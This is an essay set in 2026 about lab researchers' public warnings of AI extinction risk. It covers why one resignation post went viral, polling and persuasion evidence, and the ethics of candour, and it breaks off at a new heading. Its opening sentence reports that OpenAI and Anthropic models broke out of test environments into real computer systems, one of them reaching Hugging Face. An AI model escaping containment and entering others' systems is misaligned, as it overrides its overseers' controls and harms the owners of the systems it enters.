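There had already been alarming news that summer. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In OpenAI's case the target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to slow automated AI development. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it was risky to race towards models that build their own successors, and that he favoured binding rules on the pace.

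Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate, though not fake, given the pressure they are under. He said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

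Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the same reply, he gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which was his own and not a company forecast. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

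Other researchers backed them both. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and was joining its board that week, had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

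The day after Coxon's post, Newport wrote that he found the replies more shocking than the resignation. That seems right, because a company can discount statements by an employee who has just quit much more easily than statements by the current head of the team responsible for the problem.

Television stations covered the story immediately. The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative outlet hostile to Coxon, complained that he had appeared on almost every station in one evening. Much of the coverage presented the 10% figure as new, though researchers had been sharing such numbers for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares the effect to hearing Boeing's head of safety say before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

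Politicians reacted within two days. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) collects the American statements. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said that AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a kill switch, and Bernie Sanders called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the country needed guardrails. In Britain a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Rozen reports that Democrats led the calls for rules and that fewer Republicans joined them.

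OpenAI said on 9 September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic did not at first respond as a company. By early October, Ortutay and Sanders wrote that leaders of frontier labs were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

The warnings clearly changed what some politicians said that week. Representative Don Beyer said he hoped "warnings like these" would persuade his colleagues to act. It is less clear that the warnings changed which policies anyone wanted. Lieu already had his kill switch proposal, and Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Cruz's remarks look like the biggest shift, but he was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, before Coxon posted (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

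### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's claim was not new. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Lichtenberg gives no view count for his warning, which appeared in a newspaper interview. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a post that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his letter drew about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post reached 142 million in roughly a day and a half.

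These figures are counts of views, not people. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person scrolling past it five times can add five. A view also doesn't mean that the person read the post or believed it. But Coxon had more than 20 times Leike's views and more than 100 times Sharma's, although he was junior to both, and those ratios are too large for these limitations to explain.

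Lichtenberg overstates the likeness when he calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. In the line he quotes, Leike complains about a company's priorities, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Sharma's letter was vaguer still. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", with AI only one of them. Readers needed no background to understand Coxon, who said that everyone might die, named the culprits and gave a date. A senior colleague then confirmed his claim with a number.

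The audience had changed too. When Hinton spoke, ChatGPT was about five months old and most people were still amazed by it. By September 2026, a large majority of Americans opposed having a data center near them, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict it. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of that year. Many people who saw Coxon's post therefore already had a grievance against the companies he was accusing.

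Luck probably played a part as well, and there is good experimental evidence that it can play a large one. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers split these people into eight groups, each with its own running count. The hits became much bigger than when people chose without seeing the counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but chance decided much of the rest. A clear and frightening post by an insider was likely to do well in September 2026, but whether it got 10 million views or 150 million may have depended on who shared it in the first hour.

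### Availability cascades

Lichtenberg's less comfortable explanation for the uproar comes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) describes how the spread of a belief about a danger can make it spread further. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Each time someone voices the worry, it comes to mind more easily for everyone who hears, so more of them voice it. People who know little about the danger take the growing number of worried people as evidence. Others join in, or keep their doubts quiet, because disagreeing has become awkward.

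Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch worked out the part about evidence in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Suppose two restaurants stand side by side, and each passer-by has a private hunch about which is better that is right two times in three. The first diner has a hunch for the left one and goes in. The second has the same hunch and follows. The third has a hunch for the right one but goes left, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after that also goes left, whatever their own hunch, so their choices add no information about which restaurant is better. The first two hunches will both be wrong one time in nine, and then everyone ends up in the worse restaurant even though each person chose sensibly.

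A cascade can spread a true warning as far as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against what he said. But people should be careful when counting a claim's supporters. Someone who read Hubinger's estimate, heard Hinton call it reasonable and then saw it in a dozen headlines had come across only two people's judgements, because the headlines just repeated the estimate. Hinton had long given a similar figure himself.

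A person who asks a cousin in the field about catastrophic risk from AI is sensibly trying to hear from someone who has examined the evidence, instead of adopting a belief because others hold it. The cousin can only help by giving a judgement they formed independently, or by admitting that they are repeating what colleagues believe.

### What the polls can and cannot show

Polls taken in September found high levels of worry, but pollsters can detect a rise only by asking the same question before and after. A few did this around this episode and earlier ones.

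In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% expected more harm. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in September, after the warnings, 53% did. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. The big change came earlier, as only 44% had expected more harm in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll.

Polls allow a similar check on the effect of Hinton's warning. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. In May, Hinton left Google, and hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When YouGov (2023) asked again in November, concern was slightly lower. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About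 AI?* reports still lower concern in a survey with nearly identical wording, taken about six months after Leike's resignation.

| Question | Pollster | Before | After | Warnings in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46%, April 2023 | 43%, November 2023 | Hinton; the one-sentence statement |
| The same, in nearly the same words | YouGov, then the survey in MarketingProfs | 43%, November 2023 | 36%, late 2024 | Leike |
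| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | Sharma |
| The same | Quinnipiac | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | The July letter; Coxon and Hubinger |

These figures seem discouraging for anyone who hopes to change minds by speaking out. The only clear rise, in the third row, came in the period with the least noticed warning. Pew Research Center (2026) has a longer series on whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The concerned share jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed within two points of that level through June 2026, regardless of who resigned. The jump coincided with Hinton's warning, but also with the arrival of ChatGPT, which far more people noticed.

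However, the figures are weaker evidence of failure than they look. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, which Coxon didn't mention. Someone can come to believe that AI might kill everyone in the 2030s and still expect it to save them time this year. YouGov's April 2023 baseline may also have already included some of the worry that Hinton might otherwise have caused, because less than two weeks earlier a much-publicised open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

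Polls also can't detect small effects. Suppose that Coxon's 150 million views came from 30 million American adults, and that the post moved one in twenty of them from unconcerned to concerned. That would be 1.5 million people, a remarkable result for one post, but only about half a percentage point of the adult population. With about a thousand respondents in each poll, a change has to reach four or five points before it is unlikely to be chance. Even if one reader in five had changed their mind, the polls would probably not have detected it.

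However, YouGov reported its survey of 18 to 21 September under a headline saying that concerns were rising quickly, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a similar rise in Britain after the week's warnings. Worry about AI's risks may well have risen while expectations about daily life stayed the same.

Even a proven rise would not show that the researchers had caused it. The models' escapes in the summer had also frightened people, and the companies' announcements about them were still recent. On the day that Coxon posted, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and saying that it had begun training a much more powerful one. The fight over data centers continued throughout the period. Opinion of AI had also been worsening for months. Semafor reports that in a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share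 of people who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

A convincing test would have asked the same people about extinction in August and again in late September, then compared those who had seen Coxon's post with those who had not. Researchers could run such a test with a panel like the one the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed twice before September. Even then, the two groups would differ in other ways, because X shows users more of what already interests them.

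### An hour with a speaker

The evidence is a little better for lecture audiences. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Before and after, people used their phones to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably permanent, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

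*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the event seem far more persuasive than it was. People chose among seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the study treats each answer as the midpoint of its band, so the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

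The people who had heard least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups had started from similar estimates. Ten people are too few to prove anything about experts, but the overall pattern makes sense, because people aren't surprised by arguments they have already heard.

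People who know little about a subject are the easiest to sway in either direction. If a capable sceptic had spoken instead, the newcomers might have moved 12 points down. The event also left people more confident, newcomers most of all, though it lasted only about an hour and one side had a speaker while the other had just a moderator's questions. Anyone explaining the risk to a relative who has never thought about it should expect to have similar influence and should be a little uneasy about it.

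There are several reasons to think the measured shift is too large. The study had no control group, so we don't know how much people's answers would have changed after a talk on another subject. The speaker and the moderator wrote up the study themselves. The audience was self-selected and gave its second answers minutes after the talk, when agreeing with the speaker was easiest. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if people who weren't persuaded were the most likely to leave early, their absence inflated the result. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so the study also can't show whether the shift lasted.

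### Conversations on other subjects

Research on other topics has stronger designs and examines situations closer to a chat with a relative. The classic study is *Personal Influence* (Katz and Lazarsfeld, 1955). Interviewers asked roughly 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, how they had recently changed their minds about groceries, fashion, films and public affairs, then followed up with the people the women named. The researchers concluded that ideas often travel in two steps, from newspapers and radio to attentive "opinion leaders", and from them to everyone else. These leaders were ordinary people who lived among those they influenced, and a woman whom others consulted about films might have no influence on politics.

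A cousin who works on AI fits that description. On this account, a post like Coxon's has part of its influence indirectly, when someone who saw it on television asks the one person they know who would understand it. The Decatur study's weakness is that it relied on people's memories of what had influenced them, and people are poor judges of that.

Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, surveyed the same 1,263 Americans twice. Those who talked more about global warming with friends and family at the time of the first survey believed more strongly by the second that scientists agree about it, and those who initially perceived more agreement went on to talk about it more. The links were modest, and the study didn't assign anyone to have a conversation, so something else about people who talk more could explain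 them. Climate conversations also work partly by telling people that nearly all experts agree. This mechanism fits AI badly, because a truthful conversation about AI catastrophe has to acknowledge that experts disagree.

The best experiments come from the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped expose unreliable data in a celebrated study of doorstep persuasion. The journal *Science* retracted that study in 2015. Their own *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) tested the technique properly. Canvassers in Miami spoke with 501 voters at their doors. Each voter was randomly assigned a conversation about recycling or one of about ten minutes about transgender people, in which the canvasser asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Voters who had the second conversation afterwards rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly,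 on a scale of 0 to 100, than voters in the recycling group did. Most of the difference remained three months later.

Later results were smaller. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), by Kalla and Broockman, reported three more experiments, covering nearly 7,000 voters. In the one on unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only presented arguments had no detectable effect. Canvassers who also swapped personal stories with voters, without judging them, shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The change lasted at least four months. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by the same pair, pooled 49 experiments on ordinary campaign contact in American general elections. Its best estimate of the effect on how people vote was zero.

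Arguments do sometimes change people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 people who believed a conspiracy theory explained why, then discussed it with a language model that answered their particular reasons with facts. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Unlike the canvassers, who made the same arguments at every door, the model replied to what each person had said. A researcher at a family dinner can do the same if they first find out what their relative is worried about.

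How far these findings apply to conversations about AI risk is uncertain. Few people have settled views about superintelligence, whereas most voters have settled views on immigration or on which party they support, and those views are tied to their identity. A conversation about superintelligence might therefore move people further, as it seems to have moved the newcomers at Harvard, but the next conversation or headline could also move them back. The listener at dinner also trusts a relative more than a canvasser they don't know. None of these studies measured a researcher answering a question from someone they know, so we can only guess at the size of that effect.

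### How far could conversations reach?

The calculation below is an illustrative guess. Most of its inputs are assumptions, pessimistic in one column and generous in the other. The pessimistic column includes only researchers who are as committed as those who signed the July letter. The generous column includes about as many people as University College London emailed for its survey of AI authors, and assumes that each conversation has the average effect of the Harvard event and that this effect is permanent.

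| Illustrative calculation for one year | Weak assumptions | Strong assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answer | 1,300 | 100,000 |
| New people each of them talks to | 10 | 50 |
| People reached | 13,000 | 5 million |
| Lasting change in each listener's estimate of the risk | 1 point | 6 points |
| Change in the average estimate of 270 million US adults, if every listener were American | 0.00005 points | 0.11 points |

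Listeners also talk to other people. Nickerson's *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008) found that when a canvasser persuaded one person in a two-person household to vote, about 60% of the effect passed to the other. If opinions about AI spread the same way and every listener lived with one other adult, the strong figure would rise to about 0.18 points, which is too small for any poll to detect.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction. Some researchers think the danger is negligible, and their conversations would offset part of the effect of the others. Overall, the conversations might even calm people down. The typical American in the Rethink Priorities survey gave a higher chance of extinction than the typical AI researcher does, so if every researcher gave an honest number and every listener moved some way towards it, the public's median estimate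 would probably fall.

Some conversations do matter more than the average. A researcher's neighbour may be a legislator's aide or a newspaper editor, and students who hear an answer in a lecture may choose their careers because of it. About one answer in many thousands also spreads online, as Hubinger's did, and reaches more people in a day than all the dinner-table conversations in the strong column would in a year. But nobody can plan for that, and a researcher who talks to a relative as if millions might be listening will not give that relative a good answer.

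For nearly everyone else, a single answer has too little effect on national opinion to matter, which removes one reason to distort it. A researcher who overstates the risk to win support for regulation, or understates it to prevent a panic, has no measurable effect on public opinion but leaves the person asking with a less accurate idea of the risk. That person may never have another chance to ask someone who works on it.

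## Does a researcher owe the listener their full view?

An honest researcher still has to decide how much to say. When a stranger asks about the risk, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 30% could say so, talk about deepfakes instead, or change the subject. None of these is a lie, but the stranger learns little from hearing about deepfakes and nothing from a change of subject. People who agree about the size of the risk disagree about how much of their view they owe to someone who asks.

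### The case for candour

Candour means saying what one believes, including what the listener would want to know but did not ask. The first argument for it is that the listener has a stake in the answer. If AI could kill everyone, it could kill the person asking, and the answer may affect how they vote or what they tell a daughter who is choosing a degree. Most people also want to know about a threat to their own lives even if they can't prevent it.

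The listener also can't check the answer alone. They can read the surveys and ask a chatbot to explain instrumental convergence, but they can't inspect an unreleased model or look up what this particular researcher thinks. They also have little hope of settling arguments that divide people who have spent their careers on them.

Someone who asks a researcher "Do you think it will kill us?" is asking what the researcher believes, so the answer is useful only if it is sincere. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that expert knowledge has little practical value to people who don't know how sound it is, and that experts therefore owe decision-makers a candid account of what they do and don't know. The essay is about decision-makers, but a parent planning for the next fifteen years is also making decisions.

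These premises strongly support a duty not to leave the listener with a false belief. Their support for a duty to volunteer everything is weaker, because the listener starts relying on the researcher only once the researcher answers. A researcher who says "I'd rather not talk about work tonight" hasn't asked anyone to rely on them.

Researchers who contribute to the risk may also have a duty to bring it up without being asked. A surgeon has to describe the dangers of an operation unprompted, because the surgeon is about to perform it. An employee of a frontier lab who believes the lab's work could kill the listener is in a similar position, except that nobody has asked the listener for consent. A university researcher who thinks the danger is negligible, and whose work adds nothing to it, has much less reason to raise the subject.

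### Ways of holding back

Two imaginary researchers, both tempted to hold something back, can help test what candour requires. One believes there is a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, and an anxious stranger on a train has just asked about it. The other puts the chance at 0.1% but favours strict safety rules, and fears that stating this estimate in public will weaken support for them.

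They could lie. The worried researcher could call the whole idea science fiction, and the sceptic could claim to lose sleep over it.

Researchers could mislead people while saying only true things, by leaving out their own views. An employee who doubts that safety tests work could tell a stranger that the company tests every model before release and has hundreds of people working on safety. A sceptic could mention that Geoffrey Hinton considers 10% a reasonable estimate of the risk without saying that they disagree, leaving the audience to assume that they share his view.

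A researcher can decline to answer, which usually leaves the listener no worse informed than before. But a pattern of refusals can mislead. If a researcher talks about AI risk when they feel hopeful and changes the subject when they don't, their friends will get too optimistic an impression of the researcher's views, even though each refusal is innocent.

Any short answer has to put something first, so a researcher has to choose what to emphasize. Starting with engineered plagues is candid if the researcher thinks they are the most urgent danger, but misleading if the researcher's main fear is loss of control over AI and plagues come first only because they sound more respectable.

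Many people think lying is worse than misleading, an intuition that *Educational Falsehoods* (Lepoutre, 2025) mentions but does not rely on. The difference matters in court, where a lawyer can ask follow-up questions. A stranger on a train who asks a researcher about AI risk doesn't know which follow-up questions to ask, and ends up with the same false belief whether the researcher lies or misleads. A better test than whether the researcher lied is whether the stranger, on later learning what the researcher really thought, would conclude that the answer was designed to hide it.

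### Soares's case for bluntness

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that people who fear AI should state their real concern plainly and without embarrassment. In his experience, many of them substitute a milder worry that they expect to be better received. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The strongest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might start to wipe everyone out in as little as three years.

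Soares thinks that when a speaker seems embarrassed by a belief, listeners treat the belief as embarrassing. A mild proposal can also make people doubt that its supporters are really alarmed. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less asked AI companies to file annual safety reports. If its supporters really thought everyone might die, he asks, why did they want so little? National politicians discussed this kind of regulation in terms of competition with China and the interests of start-ups, and the governor vetoed the bill. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both readings.

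His main new evidence is the reception of his own book, which says outright that superintelligence would kill everyone. He and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That much praise is striking for such a blunt book, but the sample is tiny, and most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they approached declined to comment. Even if a reader respected the argument enough to endorse it, an anxious stranger on a train might not benefit from hearing it.

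Soares's advice is about what people say, and it leaves them free to say it gently. He thinks someone can follow it and still tell a senator that they needn't agree and can work together on other things in the meantime. His examples of evasive sentences are also evasive only from certain speakers. Someone who is very worried about superintelligence is dodging when they say "It would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons," but someone who thinks bioweapons are the main problem is being candid.

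The same rule applies to people who disagree with Soares. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% should say without embarrassment that it looks very unlikely, even in a room full of worried colleagues. Soares wrote in the replies that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small. Other commenters corrected him, pointing to a well-known critic who put the risk at around 1% and to educated sceptics who go lower.

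### What the replies objected to

Several commenters who share much of Soares's worry still disagreed with his advice. One pointed out that uncertainty is part of many people's view. Someone whose estimate of the risk wavers between 25% and 90% would misrepresent their view by sounding sure. Soares answered that such a person may still be certain that companies are recklessly racing to build something they don't understand, and should start by saying so. That works for people who are certain of this, but someone who wavers between 0.1% and 10% may not be, in which case the candid answer is "I really don't know, and here is why."

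Another commenter warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener finds it strange. The listener may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue, or may feel unable to ask why anyone would believe it. The commenter recommended stating the concern plainly and saying which parts are easy to accept and which are contentious. Most people will readily accept that AI is a very big deal, but they may need persuading that an AI system could want to take our resources.

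A third objection was that blunt claims can help the wrong policy. Someone who puts the risk at 25% explained that they won't simply say AI development is ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it would leave the world worse off. They gave the example of Iranian leftists who confidently said the Shah's regime had to end, and who turned out to be right about the regime but badly wrong about what would replace it. This is a good reason to be specific about policy but not to conceal the 25%, since a researcher can give that estimate and also say they don't support a ban.

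Others doubted that advice that suits Soares would suit everyone. One said that both he and Soares get mixed reviews for how they come across. Nobody in the discussion had more than anecdotal evidence about which manner works best, so Soares's claim that courage is effective remains largely untested. The ethical case for candour doesn't depend on that claim, because a researcher shouldn't mislead a stranger who has a stake and is relying on the answer, even if misleading them would work better.

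### Should employees speak out?

The argument is harder for people who work at the companies. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau address people who joined frontier labs to make AI safer. They contend that many of these researchers think the current race is unacceptably likely to end in extinction or human disempowerment, and would prefer a ban on AGI. They urge them to say so publicly.

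Soares and Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, debated this in the replies. Soares argued that silence misleads policymakers, who look to the people inside the labs for a signal. When those people discuss their technical hopes on podcasts without ever saying they wish the race would stop, he argued, listeners conclude that the scientists have things under control. He saw a large difference between "there is a lot of risk" and "please stop everyone, including us", and said officials have noticed that they never hear the second.

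Nanda disagreed partly because he doesn't favour a ban, which he thinks is politically unlikely. He also argued that a public statement by an employee will either go unnoticed, and so achieve nothing, or annoy the senior people whose decisions the employee hopes to influence. He thought an internal memo would usually do more good. He said companies let employees speak to journalists on the understanding that they won't cause trouble, and communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. In his account, an employee who ignored this would probably lose permission to speak, and would risk being fired only if they carried on after that.

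Nanda also argued that the public should assume that anyone speaking for a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He conceded that some viewers of his interviews would miss this and draw the wrong conclusions, which he regretted but considered an acceptable tradeoff. Soares replied that a safety researcher who believes "this is insane" but would lose the job for saying so should consider leaving and giving that as the reason.

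The discounting argument is reasonable for conference talks, but it fails for conversations within a family. Someone who asks a cousin about AI wants to hear what the cousin's company leaves off its website, not a spokesperson's answer. Discounting is also unfair to honest employees. If the public assumes that every employee's calm is a pose, an employee who sincerely thinks the risk is tiny can't say so and be believed.

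The claim about influence depends on facts that outsiders can't easily check, and employees in the thread reported different experiences. One who works on making Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said that expressing such views inside the company had few negative social consequences. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking in public but, in hindsight, often couldn't find a concrete reason for it. Two people at OpenAI opposed a pause, and one of them thought the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny. Their silence would also have misled readers, by making employees seem more worried than they are.

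Nanda also said he'd be shocked if more than 50 lab employees ever publicly asked for everyone, including their own employer, to shut down. That may still be right, but employees have become much more willing to speak publicly. More than 1,300 signed the July 2026 letter, though its request was milder.

### What the companies allow

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, on pain of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. The following month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Nanda among them, published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to promise four things:

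- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk.
- They would give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent body.
- They would let current and former employees raise such concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

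More than two years later, companies meet these requests only in part. Google DeepMind's staff contracts have contained a lifelong clause against disparaging the company. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, drawing on Washington Post reporting from November 2026, says Google has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but hasn't changed the old ones. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that an executive then told British staff the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving.

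Breese's article is about Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October over Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the Pentagon. She had always been prepared to be fired for activism, but saw being sued by one of the world's richest companies as a different matter. A promise not to enforce a clause removes some of that fear, though managers can change their minds. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, quotes an anonymous employee who thought that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

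OpenAI fired three safety researchers at the start of October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three deny sharing anything outside the mandates of their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who help whistleblowers and aren't neutral, says one of the three had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. It also reports that another says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

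The stated reason for the firing was the handling of information, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI fires people for their opinions about extinction. Colleagues may well have become more careful anyway. Yet employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns on AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic.

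Companies can also shape what the public hears without silencing anyone. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described a large staff of lawyers, policy people and communications people who combed through papers for anything unflattering. Even if every paper that passes such a review is accurate, someone who read them all would still come away too optimistic. The organisation misleads the public by selecting what gets published, though the individual researchers may not have misled anybody.

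The law protects a narrower kind of speech than the letter asked for. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to their own managers. It was not written for conversations with relatives. Even with the constraints on them, though, most employees can say a good deal in private. A personal estimate of the chance of extinction is not a trade secret, and hardly any company would want to be seen punishing an employee for sharing one with a cousin. An employee who can't discuss unreleased models can say that some things are confidential, so that the cousin at least knows the answer is incomplete.

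### Effective or honest?

Climate scientists argued about this decades earlier. In 1989 Stephen Schneider, one of the first to warn the public about global warming, told the magazine Discover that scientists were in a double bind. As scientists, they had to include every doubt and caveat. But they also wanted to make the world better, and the need for media coverage encouraged them to offer scary scenarios and simple, dramatic statements. He said each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest". He added that he hoped this meant being both. For years afterwards, critics quoted the passage without that last sentence as proof that climate scientists approved of exaggeration.

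Schneider described the temptation accurately, but "balance" is an unfortunate word because it suggests that a large enough gain can justify a little dishonesty. The researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% seems to face this choice. If saying "one in a thousand" destroyed support for safety rules, being effective would mean keeping quiet or inflating the number.

The polls suggest that a researcher who doubts AI will cause extinction can say so without losing much public support for safety standards, since far more Americans want those standards than expect extinction. This researcher can say that extinction looks very unlikely and that they still want strict rules, perhaps because smaller disasters are much more likely.

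Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) argue that climate scientists have tended to understate rather than exaggerate, which they call erring on the side of least drama. They discuss predictions of Arctic ozone loss and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and suggest that scientists' norms of restraint and moderation push them towards understatement. A researcher who puts the risk at 30% and tells the stranger that there are "some concerns" may be following the same habit without meaning to mislead, but the stranger will still think the researcher's estimate is much lower than 30%.

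Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014) give more exact guidance in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*. They propose five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. Honesty is one of the principles that matter in themselves, and Lepoutre quotes the paper's description of it as "intrinsic to science". Others are only means to an end, and scientists may trade these against one another.

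The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 assessment projected that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. The report disclosed the omission, but someone who saw only the numbers could have underestimated the danger. An AI researcher misleads listeners in the same way by describing only the risks that are easy to estimate, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and leaving out loss of control because nobody can calculate that risk.

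On the train, these principles let the researcher leave out details an anxious stranger doesn't need, such as the survey medians or the definition of instrumental convergence. The researcher can be less precise to keep the answer relevant, but they must be honest, so they can't say "you've nothing to worry about". They can first say that their own view isn't very cheerful and ask whether the stranger wants to hear it. If the stranger says no, the researcher can withhold the 30% figure without deceiving anybody.

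### Is honesty a duty at all?

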